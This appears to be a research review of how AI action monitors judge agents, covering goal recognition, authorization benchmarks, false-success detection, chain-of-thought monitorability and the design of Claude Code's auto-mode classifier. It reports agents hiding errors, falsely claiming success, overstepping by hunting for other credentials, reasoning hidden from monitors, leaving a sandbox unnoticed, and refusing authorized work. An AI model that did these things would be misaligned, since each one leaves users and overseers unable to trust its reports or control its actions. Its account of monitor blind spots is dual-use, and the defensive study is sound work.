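Suppose an agent cleaning up branches on a shared server deletes a colleague's unfinished branch, and this loss is the fault to be detected. The monitor has access only to the user's messages and the agent's commands. After the deletion, the agent issues the same commands whether or not anyone needed the branch. If the colleague complains to the user in person and the user never mentions it in the session, the monitor may never detect the fault. It would detect the fault immediately if it also had access to which branches were unmerged and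 who owned them. Even then, diagnosability guarantees detection only after the fault has occurred.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines worst-case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps an agent following an optimal plan can take while its actions still fit more than one goal. In the paper's example, an airport hall has a gate for domestic flights on one side and a gate for international flights on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the measure is 4. Adding a single barrier forces passengers to turn at once, which reduces the measure to 0 without making either route longer.

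This result depends on passengers taking the shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) also gives results for passengers who may waste up to two steps. The measure then rises to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and reducing the measure to 0 takes three barriers. If some squares of the floor have no sensor, a passenger who takes the shortest route can advance one step unrecognized even with the single barrier in place. Adding one sensor fixes this. Keren and colleagues note that when the observer's view is partial, a goal can stay hidden even if the agent's behavior fits no other goal.

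In the branches example, the agent might be tidying the user's machine or the server. It could start either job by listing the server's branches to see what has been merged, so the two goals share one step and the measure is 1. The second step is the deletion, so a monitor can identify the goal in time only if it checks commands before they run. A project could separate the goals earlier by requiring agents to request write access to the server before they do anything else there. That would show the monitor whether the agent planned to delete local or server branches, but not whether the user wanted them deleted.

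Sometimes a monitor doesn't need the goal at all, because it is enforcing an explicit rule about the order of events. Researchers in run-time verification, which checks a running program against such rules, have worked out what a monitor can conclude from a record that is still growing. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts:

- True means that the record satisfies the rule however it continues.
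- False means that the record breaks the rule however it continues.
- Inconclusive means that the outcome still depends on what happens next.

One example from Bauer and colleagues is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its setup function. The equivalent rule for the branches is that the agent may not delete anything until the user has approved it. If the agent deletes a branch first, the verdict is false, and no later approval can change it. If the approval comes first, the verdict is true. Until one of these events happens, the verdict is inconclusive. Their monitors reach a true or false verdict as soon as the record allows.

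For some rules, a monitor can never reach a conclusive verdict, however long it watches. One example is the rule that whenever an agent deletes a branch, someone eventually restores it. A missing branch might still be restored, so the monitor can't conclude that the rule has been broken. An agent might also delete another branch later, so the monitor can't conclude that the rule will always hold.

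These verdicts handle uncertainty about the future, but they are reliable only if the monitor sees every event the rule mentions. If the user approved the deletion in a phone call, the monitor would wrongly report a violation. A developer can extend the definition to cover gaps in the past, so that the monitor returns true or false only if every complete record consistent with what it saw would give that verdict. A deletion with no visible approval then becomes inconclusive. This better reflects the evidence, but the verdict will stay inconclusive unless someone later mentions the call, and the monitor still has to decide how to respond to the command.

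### What a missing event means

A monitor that must give a verdict has to assume something about the events it can't see. If it sees no approval, it can assume that nobody gave one or that someone probably gave it elsewhere. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when a person makes such assumptions while rating an AI agent and developers then train the agent on the ratings.

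In the paper's main example, an agent is supposed to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention the installation could mean either that the agent never tried to install the software, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. The probability the evaluator assigns to the second explanation determines what the agent learns.

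Suppose, for example, that an evaluator gives −5 to a failure that appears in the log, −6 to a failure that the agent has hidden, and 0 to not trying. If the log shows no attempt, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it didn't try, the average score is −3. That is better than the −5 for a logged failure, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors. Logging the failure would score higher only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that an agent with no logged attempt had hidden a failure.

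Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can prove that it did the work by producing a long, detailed log, but the evaluator would rather not read one. If the evaluator assumes that the agent skipped the job whenever there is no message, training rewards the agent for producing the long log.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the agent raises its score by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to be underestimated less. They prove that an agent trained on such ratings must show at least one of these failures if its behavior isn't truly the best and the truly best behavior doesn't get the highest ratings. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. In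 simulations of the first example, agents switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly where the theory predicted.

The mathematics uses only the evaluator's beliefs and preferences, so it should also apply to an AI monitor whose verdicts developers use for training. If the monitor treats every deletion without a visible complaint as harmless, training on its verdicts favors deletions that nobody complains about in the session. If developers never train on the verdicts, the assumption still causes wrong verdicts, but the agent doesn't learn from them.

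Correcting for the evaluator's assumptions helps only partly. Lang and colleagues trained agents in four simulated cases with a method that accounted for what the evaluator believed about unseen events. The method found the best behavior in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method is limited because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings show only the average value the evaluator places on the two kinds of installation. No training method can recover the separate values from that average.

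Lang and colleagues also describe an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. This evaluator would estimate the agent's average performance correctly, even without observing anything. But a monitor can't decide whether to block a particular deletion just from knowing that 2% of the agent's deletions are unauthorized.

### Do language-model agents fit the theory?

Goal recognition works best on agents that consistently choose efficient plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, does this in grid mazes. The model moved one step at a time with the whole maze in view, and the study compared each step with the best possible one. The share of optimal steps fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls.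 A single value of β therefore wouldn't describe even this one model, because it chose less consistently on harder problems.

The model's errors also followed a pattern. In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. An observer who assumed the agent was avoiding unnecessary steps would conclude that it was trying to get the key, when its only assignment was to reach the goal square.

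A credentials file may attract an agent in the same way. An agent that reads one while fixing a deployment may have opened it because it looked relevant, which makes the read even weaker evidence of theft. The mazes are far simpler than real work and the model is well behind the best current ones, so the percentages may not carry over. The test does show that a recognizer needs to model how this kind of agent goes wrong, not just allow for random errors.

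Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that an observer's ability to infer an agent's goals is limited when the agent's picture of the world differs from reality. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch because it thinks the branch is its own, a monitor that knows the true owner could mistakenly infer that the agent wanted to destroy the colleague's work. To infer the right goal, the monitor would have to know what the agent believed.

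Agents can also have several goals at once. Ramírez and Geffner treat each combination of goals as a separate candidate, as they did for the hacker who might both steal information and vandalize a server. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and the observer still has to think of every goal in advance.

Omitting a possible goal can seriously distort a monitor's inference about intent. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that wanted to share a script for debugging and tried to post it to GitHub's text-sharing service. Suppose the monitor in the credentials example also considers that the agent may want to send the file to an outside service for help with debugging. This goal has a prior probability of 5%, the prior for an ordinary fix falls to 94%, and reading and sending the file each save 4 under the new goal. After both actions, the credentials have left the company whatever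 the agent's goal, but the probability that it is collecting credentials is 15% instead of 52%, and the most likely explanation, at 73%, is that it wants help.

This is the main difficulty with overeager agents, which overstep while trying to help. In another incident from the log, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. A perfect goal recognizer would correctly report that the agent was trying to finish its task, but that wouldn't determine whether the monitor should block the search. The login error makes finding another token useful for the assigned task as well as for credential collection. If the search saves 4 under both goals in the formula, the probability of credential collection stays at 1%.

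### Judging authorization instead of motive

A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty by checking whether the user authorized the action, regardless of the agent's goal. Anthropic designed its monitor for Claude Code to apply this test, which is stricter than checking whether the action relates to the user's goal. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and it treats a message such as "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

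Under this rule, the monitor in the credentials example needs no list of goals, prior probabilities or β. The user asked for a working deployment and never agreed to send credentials to an outside address, so the monitor should block the transfer whether the agent was stealing the file, asking for help with it or making a mistake.

But the monitor now has to infer the user's intent instead of the agent's. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The sample is small, but the errors suggest that judging consent is harder for this monitor than recognizing a dangerous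 command.

Wang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should have users state their intent directly where possible. If a user writes a rule that the agent may read only files in the project folder, software can check each read without inferring anything. A model deciding whether reading a system password file is "relevant" to fixing a web application must guess at the user's setup and tolerance for risk. Wang and colleagues also found that none of the 21 production systems they surveyed in April 2026 checked actions against an intent inferred from the user's prompt. That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's monitor, which does something very similar. Explicit rules also have gaps, because users can't foresee everything an agent will need to do.

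A user can also authorize too much. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If an attacker wrote the file, the user appears to have permitted whatever it contains. The monitor then has to decide how far the permission extends, because the user didn't state a limit.

Judging authorization also misses harmful aims that an agent pursues through permitted actions, as when the agent in Kanchi's test exaggerated the severity of its own incident. It also covers only one action, while knowing the agent's goal helps predict the next ones. If an agent deleted a branch because it misread a name, correcting the name may be enough. But if it was pursuing its own goal, blocking the deletion leaves that goal in place, and the agent may pursue it through actions the user has authorized. Anthropic accepts this limitation and regards monitoring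 the agent's reasoning as a complement, since the reasoning may reveal a harmful aim when the actions look innocent.

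## Measured effects of each kind of missing context

The clearest way to measure the effect of a missing fact is to change only that fact. An experimenter writes two cases with the same request, command and target, makes the action acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other, and checks whether a model judges both correctly. A model that always allows or always blocks gets only one case in each pair right, so it can't pass a pair through general caution or permissiveness. Two benchmarks from late 2026 apply this matched-pair method to authorization. The evidence on other kinds of context comes from less controlled comparisons, and scores differ too much between studies to rank the kinds by importance.

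### Authorization

SudoBench, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, contains 135 matched pairs of cases set in a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete any action items in it. The memo, which is identical in both cases, includes a request to send a client's contact list to a named colleague. The software that runs the agent adds a header naming the memo's author. In the first case, the header names a verified member of staff, so the agent should send the list. In the second, it names an outsider whose identity the software could not verify, so the agent should not send it. The correct action depends on authorship in 45 pairs and on the list of actions permitted in the session in the other 90.

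Siu and colleagues ran ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on every pair in April and May 2026. They simulated the tools, so no model actually sent anything.

| Facts the model received | Right in both cases | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Acted only in the forbidden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Author of each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
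| Permitted actions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

With neither fact, the two cases look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is due to chance. The opposite result, acting only when forbidden, was almost as common. Average accuracy across the two cases was 50.6%, close to the 50% that theory predicts when the cases look identical. With both facts, average accuracy rose to 74.2%.

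Each fact helped on the pairs where the verdict depended on it. Naming the author raised success from 6.2% to 49.6% on the pairs that depended on authorship and had no significant effect on the rest. But on the authorship pairs, six of the ten models did worse when given both facts than when given only the author, by up to 15.6 percentage points, mostly because they carried out fewer authorized requests. Extra information would not make an ideal monitor worse, so the drop was due to the models' errors.

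Almost all of the improvement came from refusing unauthorized requests, which the models did 40% of the time without context and 86% of the time with both facts. They failed 37–39% of authorized requests regardless of the context they received. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of those failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data") without mentioning permission. In another 12%, it claimed that some authorization was missing when the software had not reported this. This second mistake rose from 4% of failures when the models received only the author to 15% when they also received the permissions, because some models misread the list of permissions.

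SudoBench tests the model that acts, not a separate monitor, so its failure rate on authorized requests is not a false positive rate. A monitor only has to let an authorized email through, whereas the agent has to find the file and send it. When the agent had both facts, 15% of its failures on authorized requests happened because it ran out of turns, which can't happen to a monitor that gives a single verdict. But a monitor could easily share the agent's habit of refusing because data is sensitive. Siu and colleagues also calculated that if software blocked every unauthorized call, success on both cases would reach only 63%, because blocking can't make an agent finish authorized work.

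*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that approve or block someone else's action, a task closer to a monitor's job. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 scenarios, each placing a single operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, an employee may issue a refund under an active delegation but not after it has been revoked. Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 contexts independently and all agreed on 186.

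AuthorizationPairs gave every reviewer the evidence that decided the case, so it measures how well reviewers use authorization evidence, not the effect of withholding it. The main test used 160 inputs, half of them permitted.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | Permitted requests blocked (of 80) | Unusable answers (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
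| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Two reviewers made no errors, so the evidence was sufficient and the others failed to use it. Qwen3Guard, a control, sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content and can't take a custom policy. It allowed 90% of the forbidden requests, because a refund looks equally harmless with or without permission.

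The PolicyGuard row shows how a broken monitor can look like a cautious one. The system blocks a request whenever it can't parse the reviewer's answer, and this accounts for all 67 of PolicyGuard's blocks, 33 of them on forbidden requests and 34 on permitted ones. PolicyGuard never gave a usable denial, but a developer who counted only blocked violations would credit it with stopping 41% of them.

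Jing and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out the policy's requirements, its findings and its evidence along with each decision. In the first run, the model let no forbidden requests through, but 58 of the 80 blocks came from malformed answers. It also let only 10 of the 80 permitted requests through. When Jing and colleagues forced its output into a valid format, it still allowed no forbidden requests, and the number of permitted requests it allowed rose to 71. The model's judgment had been much better than its first results suggested. However, the repaired version was still not reliable, since it let 6 forbidden requests through in one of three later runs with different settings.

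Adding a second reviewer can also cause more errors than it corrects. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests from the public examples of OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems for managing access rights, and used each system's own software to determine the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of the 767 permitted ones. When GPT-OSS Safeguard reviewed everything Qwen had approved, it caught the wrong approval but also vetoed 171 permitted requests.

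On that mix of requests, the second reviewer is worth having only if a miss is more than 171 times as bad as a wrongful block. If only 2% of actions were unauthorized, as in the worked example above, and error rates stayed the same, adding the second reviewer would cause about 2,200 wrongful blocks per 10,000 actions and prevent less than half a violation on average. The estimate of violations prevented is very rough because it rests on a single case. Other combinations worked well. For example, adding Qwen3.5-27B after the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only 8 more permitted requests.

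Safeguard had scored perfectly on the 160 written scenarios but was right on only 84.2% of these requests, so a monitor's accuracy can depend on the form authorization takes. In one case, it denied an employee access to an expense she had submitted. The policy made every submitter an editor and every editor a viewer, but Safeguard failed to combine the two rules.

### The scope of a vague request

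A user may clearly authorize something without saying how far that permission extends. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests Claude Code's auto mode with such requests. Its 128 prompts cover four kinds of software operations work. Each makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which targets it covers, how much damage could result or how risky the work is. The agents took 253 actions that changed something.

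Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unacceptable actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Anthropic's own figure for overeager actions is 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. Anthropic measured the monitor on actions from real sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The failure rate in ordinary use would also depend on how often users are this vague, so the 81% doesn't estimate it.

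Coverage explains a smaller part of the gap. By design, the system did not send 93 of the 253 actions to its classifier, the model that judges them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, confirms that some actions still skipped the classifier in a later version. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones.

The classifier's false positive rate on those 160 actions was 31.9%. It blocked acceptable actions about as often as unacceptable ones (29.7%), so its verdicts did not separate the two on this workload. This could happen if the monitor's view contained no information about the intended scope, or if the monitor overlooked clues that were there. Ji and colleagues scored each action against an oracle, which gives a definite answer even where the prompt leaves the question open, so at least some of the misses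 were probably unavoidable. Repeating the test with the scope written into each prompt would show how many.

The test dates from April 2026. Anthropic's monitor has since begun to receive the git status, which can show what a command would destroy but not what the user meant "clean up" to cover.

### The state of the environment

An agent usually reports what it did, and the report may be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the environment shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might announce a $686 refund when the database contains none. A monitor that can't query the database has to decide whether to believe the agent.

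Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. The agent failed 1,730 runs by this test and claimed success in 616 of them. Five models then estimated whether the agent had completed the task in each of 295 sampled runs.

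Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Three of the judges saw all four of these views:

| View | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 |
| Run without the agent's closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 |
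| User's requests and tool outputs only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 |
| Full task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 |

The other two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, never scored above 0.573. The best result in the experiment came from removing the agent's closing message, because the judges had been taking confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the closing language was confident than when the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. The same bias would raise the rating of an agent that deletes the wrong branches and then reports a successful cleanup.

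Advani concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it. The best evidence is a simple classifier that Advani trained on labelled runs, using little more than counts of words and word pairs. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks, so the text did contain signs of false success that the judges missed. But the classifier had learned how agents in this benchmark tend to write when they fail, rather than how to check whether a refund exists. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or less when Advani trained it on the airline tasks and tested it on the retailer tasks, or the reverse. Its success doesn't show that a careful reader could have verified each outcome from the transcript.

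One of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the judges' weakness. When each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, so the fairer comparison is 0.83 for the classifier against 0.64 for the judge.

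Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, and none scored above 0.54. That test compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. A perfect judge of completion would mark both as incomplete and score about 0.5, so these low scores are weak evidence against the judges. All the judges are also much older than the best models of late 2026.

Access to the real state may prevent false successes. They made up 3% of failures in the telephone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, compared with 45% in the airline's tasks and 48% in the retailer's. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one of the three domains gave the customer this access, and it produced only 15 false successes.

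### Background knowledge and local rules

Sometimes a monitor has the whole record but lacks the definition of a term or a local rule needed to interpret it. The obvious remedy is to add that information to the monitor's instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on 13 models that judge whether a user's prompt is safe. These models assess text, not actions, so the results apply to action monitors only by analogy.

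Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that were ambiguous without an explanation of the slang or events they mentioned. These dated from after July 2024, so the judges were unlikely to know them. Adding an explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, from about 0.60. (F1 combines precision with the share of unsafe prompts caught, on a scale from 0 to 1.) Some judges gained more, such as GPT-OSS with 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Irrelevant explanations made no notable difference.

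Explanations brought no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which depended on local knowledge. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges already knew the terms. The judges changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained rare words, which fits the idea that an explanation matters most when a judge's verdict is not yet firm.

A rule that contradicts the judge's training is much harder to convey. Alloula and colleagues wrote two altered safety policies. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other classified even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. To follow these policies on the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. Removing the original policy had almost no effect on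 accuracy, so the judges had apparently been applying their own standards.

The judges could follow unusual rules in other circumstances. When the policy made ball sports the only unsafe subject, most judges classified every example correctly. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed their verdicts under the altered policies more than twice as often. So the judges had interpreted the altered policies correctly but still relied on the idea of safety they learned in training.

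For an action monitor, this suggests that local rules will work better when they fill a gap in its knowledge than when they contradict its training. For example, a note that the branch "kestrel" is the production branch supplies a missing fact, while a note that this team routinely force-pushes to its production branch requires the monitor to tolerate something its training probably taught it to regard as dangerous. The refusals in SudoBench look similar, since some models declined authorized requests for HR data because such data is usually sensitive. Developers should test rules that contradict a monitor's training before relying on them.

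### The agent's reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can reveal why it took an action, which the action alone often doesn't. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the difference by giving a GPT-5 Thinking monitor three views of the same runs. The first contained only the chain of thought, the second only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third everything.

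Their score multiplies the detection rate by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that gets 99% of each group right scores 0.98. Unlike precision, the score doesn't change when the behavior becomes rarer, so it allows fair comparisons between agents that misbehave at different rates.

The monitor performed moderately well when given only the agent's actions, substantially better when given only the chain of thought, and generally best when given everything. Longer chains of thought tended to be more informative. The pattern varied between agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative chain of thought of those tested, but its actions were relatively informative.

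Part of this advantage comes from what the monitor had to detect. In many of the tests, the question was why the agent gave an answer, for instance whether a hint in the prompt had influenced it. Nobody can read that from a single answer, so Guan and colleagues compared many runs with and without the hint. Suppose an agent picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so a monitor earns full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of the runs with the hint in which the agent picked the hinted answer. (In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released part of the test suite with a new filter for cases in which random variation swamps this effect.)

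Access to an agent's reasoning clearly helps a monitor judge why the agent acted. It should help less in deciding whether a user authorized a deletion, unless the agent discusses the authorization. Other tests in the suite are closer to action monitoring, including programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating and attempts to sabotage a codebase. Monitors that read the reasoning caught most of the misbehavior in these tests. They did worse when the agent's tools had failed and it claimed to have finished anyway. Such a false claim takes no planning, so the reasoning may contain no trace of it, which leaves the monitor in the same position as Advani's judges.

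Guan and colleagues found no material loss of information over two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Evidence from late 2026 is less encouraging. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from those tests that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI also published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

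One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

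OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the essay *astra is hard to monitor*, also reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. Wang et al.'s *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If that continues, each more capable generation will probably need to write down less of the reasoning that would help a monitor.

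A monitor can lose context even if its developer never changes what it receives, because a model's chain of thought can become less informative. The full view is then worth little more than the actions alone. AISI tested a monitor that saw only actions in simulations where models were told to leave a sandbox. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 left the weakest sandbox without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version was a pre-release model with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt that required the most complex actions. Because the monitor saw only actions, these figures don't show how many more attempts it would have caught by reading the models' reasoning.

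### Absent facts and unused facts

In several of these studies, supplying the missing fact removed only part of the error:

| Fact supplied | Score | Without it | With it | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and permitted actions (Siu and colleagues) | Average accuracy over both cases | 50.6% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Task specification, best judge (Advani) | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Meaning of new terms (Alloula and colleagues) | F1 | about 0.60 | about 0.66 | 1 |

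The gain from the "Without it" column to the "With it" column is a lower bound on the error caused by the missing fact, since a better model might have gained more from the same fact. In SudoBench, supplying the two facts closed about half of the gap between chance and a perfect score. The rest of the gap came mostly from the models' failure to use what they were given, with some from other causes such as the turn limit.

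A developer can tell the two kinds of error apart by supplying the missing fact and rerunning the case, as Xu did in the leak test. One rerun isn't enough, because verdicts vary even on identical input. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a plain decision on the same 80 forbidden requests three times, it allowed 3 the first time, none the second, and 14 the third.

Each kind of error also makes the other harder to detect. When the deciding fact is missing, strong and weak models do equally badly, so a developer can't tell which would make the better monitor. When Siu and colleagues supplied both facts, models got between 17.0% (Grok 4.20) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of pairs entirely right. Grok completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of authorized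 ones.

More capable models should make fewer errors when they have the relevant facts, as the two perfect scores on AuthorizationPairs suggest. Some decisions don't need a model once the relevant fact is available. In 90 of SudoBench's 135 pairs, the correct refusal follows from looking up the action in a list of permissions, which ordinary software can do without error. In the other 45, the decision also depends on which document caused the agent to act, which a list of permissions doesn't contain.

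## Why some deployed monitors are shown less on purpose

Anthropic removes much of the record before its monitor for Claude Code judges an action, and found that the monitor performed better that way. An ideal monitor would never become less accurate by receiving more of the record, because it could ignore whatever doesn't help, but real monitors can't always do this. The agent's explanations may lead a monitor to approve an action it should block, text that an attacker planted in a file may mislead it, and a long session may distract it from the few lines that determine the right decision.

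These errors come from the monitor rather than the view. Withholding text to prevent them deprives the monitor of information, and a better monitor might not need this protection. Whether it is worthwhile depends on which text the developer removes and how well the current monitor handles that text.

### What reaches the monitor in Claude Code

In auto mode, the monitor replaces the prompts that ask a user to approve each action. Users had been accepting 93% of those prompts, and Anthropic was concerned that people who see so many stop paying attention to them. Most actions never reach the monitor's classifier:

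1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. The user's own rules also apply, except for very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script. Auto mode suspends those because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
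3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Before the classifier judges an action, software removes the agent's messages, the descriptions it attached to its tool calls, and everything the tools returned. This leaves the user's messages and the tool calls themselves. In the branches example, the classifier receives the request to "clean up old branches", the command that listed the branches, and the command to delete them. It doesn't receive the list that the first command returned or the agent's explanation of why those branches looked old.

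Earlier tool calls stay in the view because the classifier may need them to work out what a command does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is instructed to judge what the script will do. The classifier then compares the action with more than twenty default rules on what to block, checks for exceptions (such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement), and considers what the user asked for.

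The agent's messages may contain false claims, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Hiding that sentence from the classifier removes little useful information, because if the user did approve the action, the approval should be in the user's own messages, which the classifier can read. But hiding the agent's messages can also remove true information that the user's messages may not contain, such as an explanation that the agent created a branch itself.

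According to Anthropic, the classifier rarely needs the tool results either. Suppose the agent follows an instruction in a file and tries to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier isn't given the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. The agent does read tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning when something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

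The design assumes that the user's messages come from the user. This is false when an agent delegates work to a subagent, a second agent that it starts and instructs, because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's session. If the user asks the main agent to "clean up old branches" and it tells the subagent to "delete every merged branch on the server", a classifier that monitors only the subagent receives what looks like an explicit order from the user to delete them.

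Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request and block the delegation. The classifier also judges the subagent's actions as they happen. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole action history, in case something the subagent read redirected it. This last check only attaches a warning to the results, after the subagent has already acted.

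### Two stages with the same view

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage judges the same input, but reasons before it answers. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

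Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that reviews had flagged later, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

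The second stage reversed about 95% of the wrongful blocks. It also reversed about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions and 4% of those on data transfers. Both stages received the same context, so these reversals did not come from additional information.

The detection rate for overeager actions minus the false positive rate was about 85 percentage points for the first stage and 83 for both stages together, so by that measure reasoning didn't separate acceptable from unacceptable actions any better. It led to a few more misses but far fewer false alarms, which matters a lot when violations are rare. If 10 in 10,000 actions were overeager, the first stage alone would catch about 9 of them and raise 850 false alarms, a precision of 1%. Both stages together would catch about 8 and raise 40 false alarms, a precision of 17%. The second stage would be worth having unless a miss was more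 than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. These are rough estimates, since the 10 in 10,000 rate is invented and 52 cases is a small sample.

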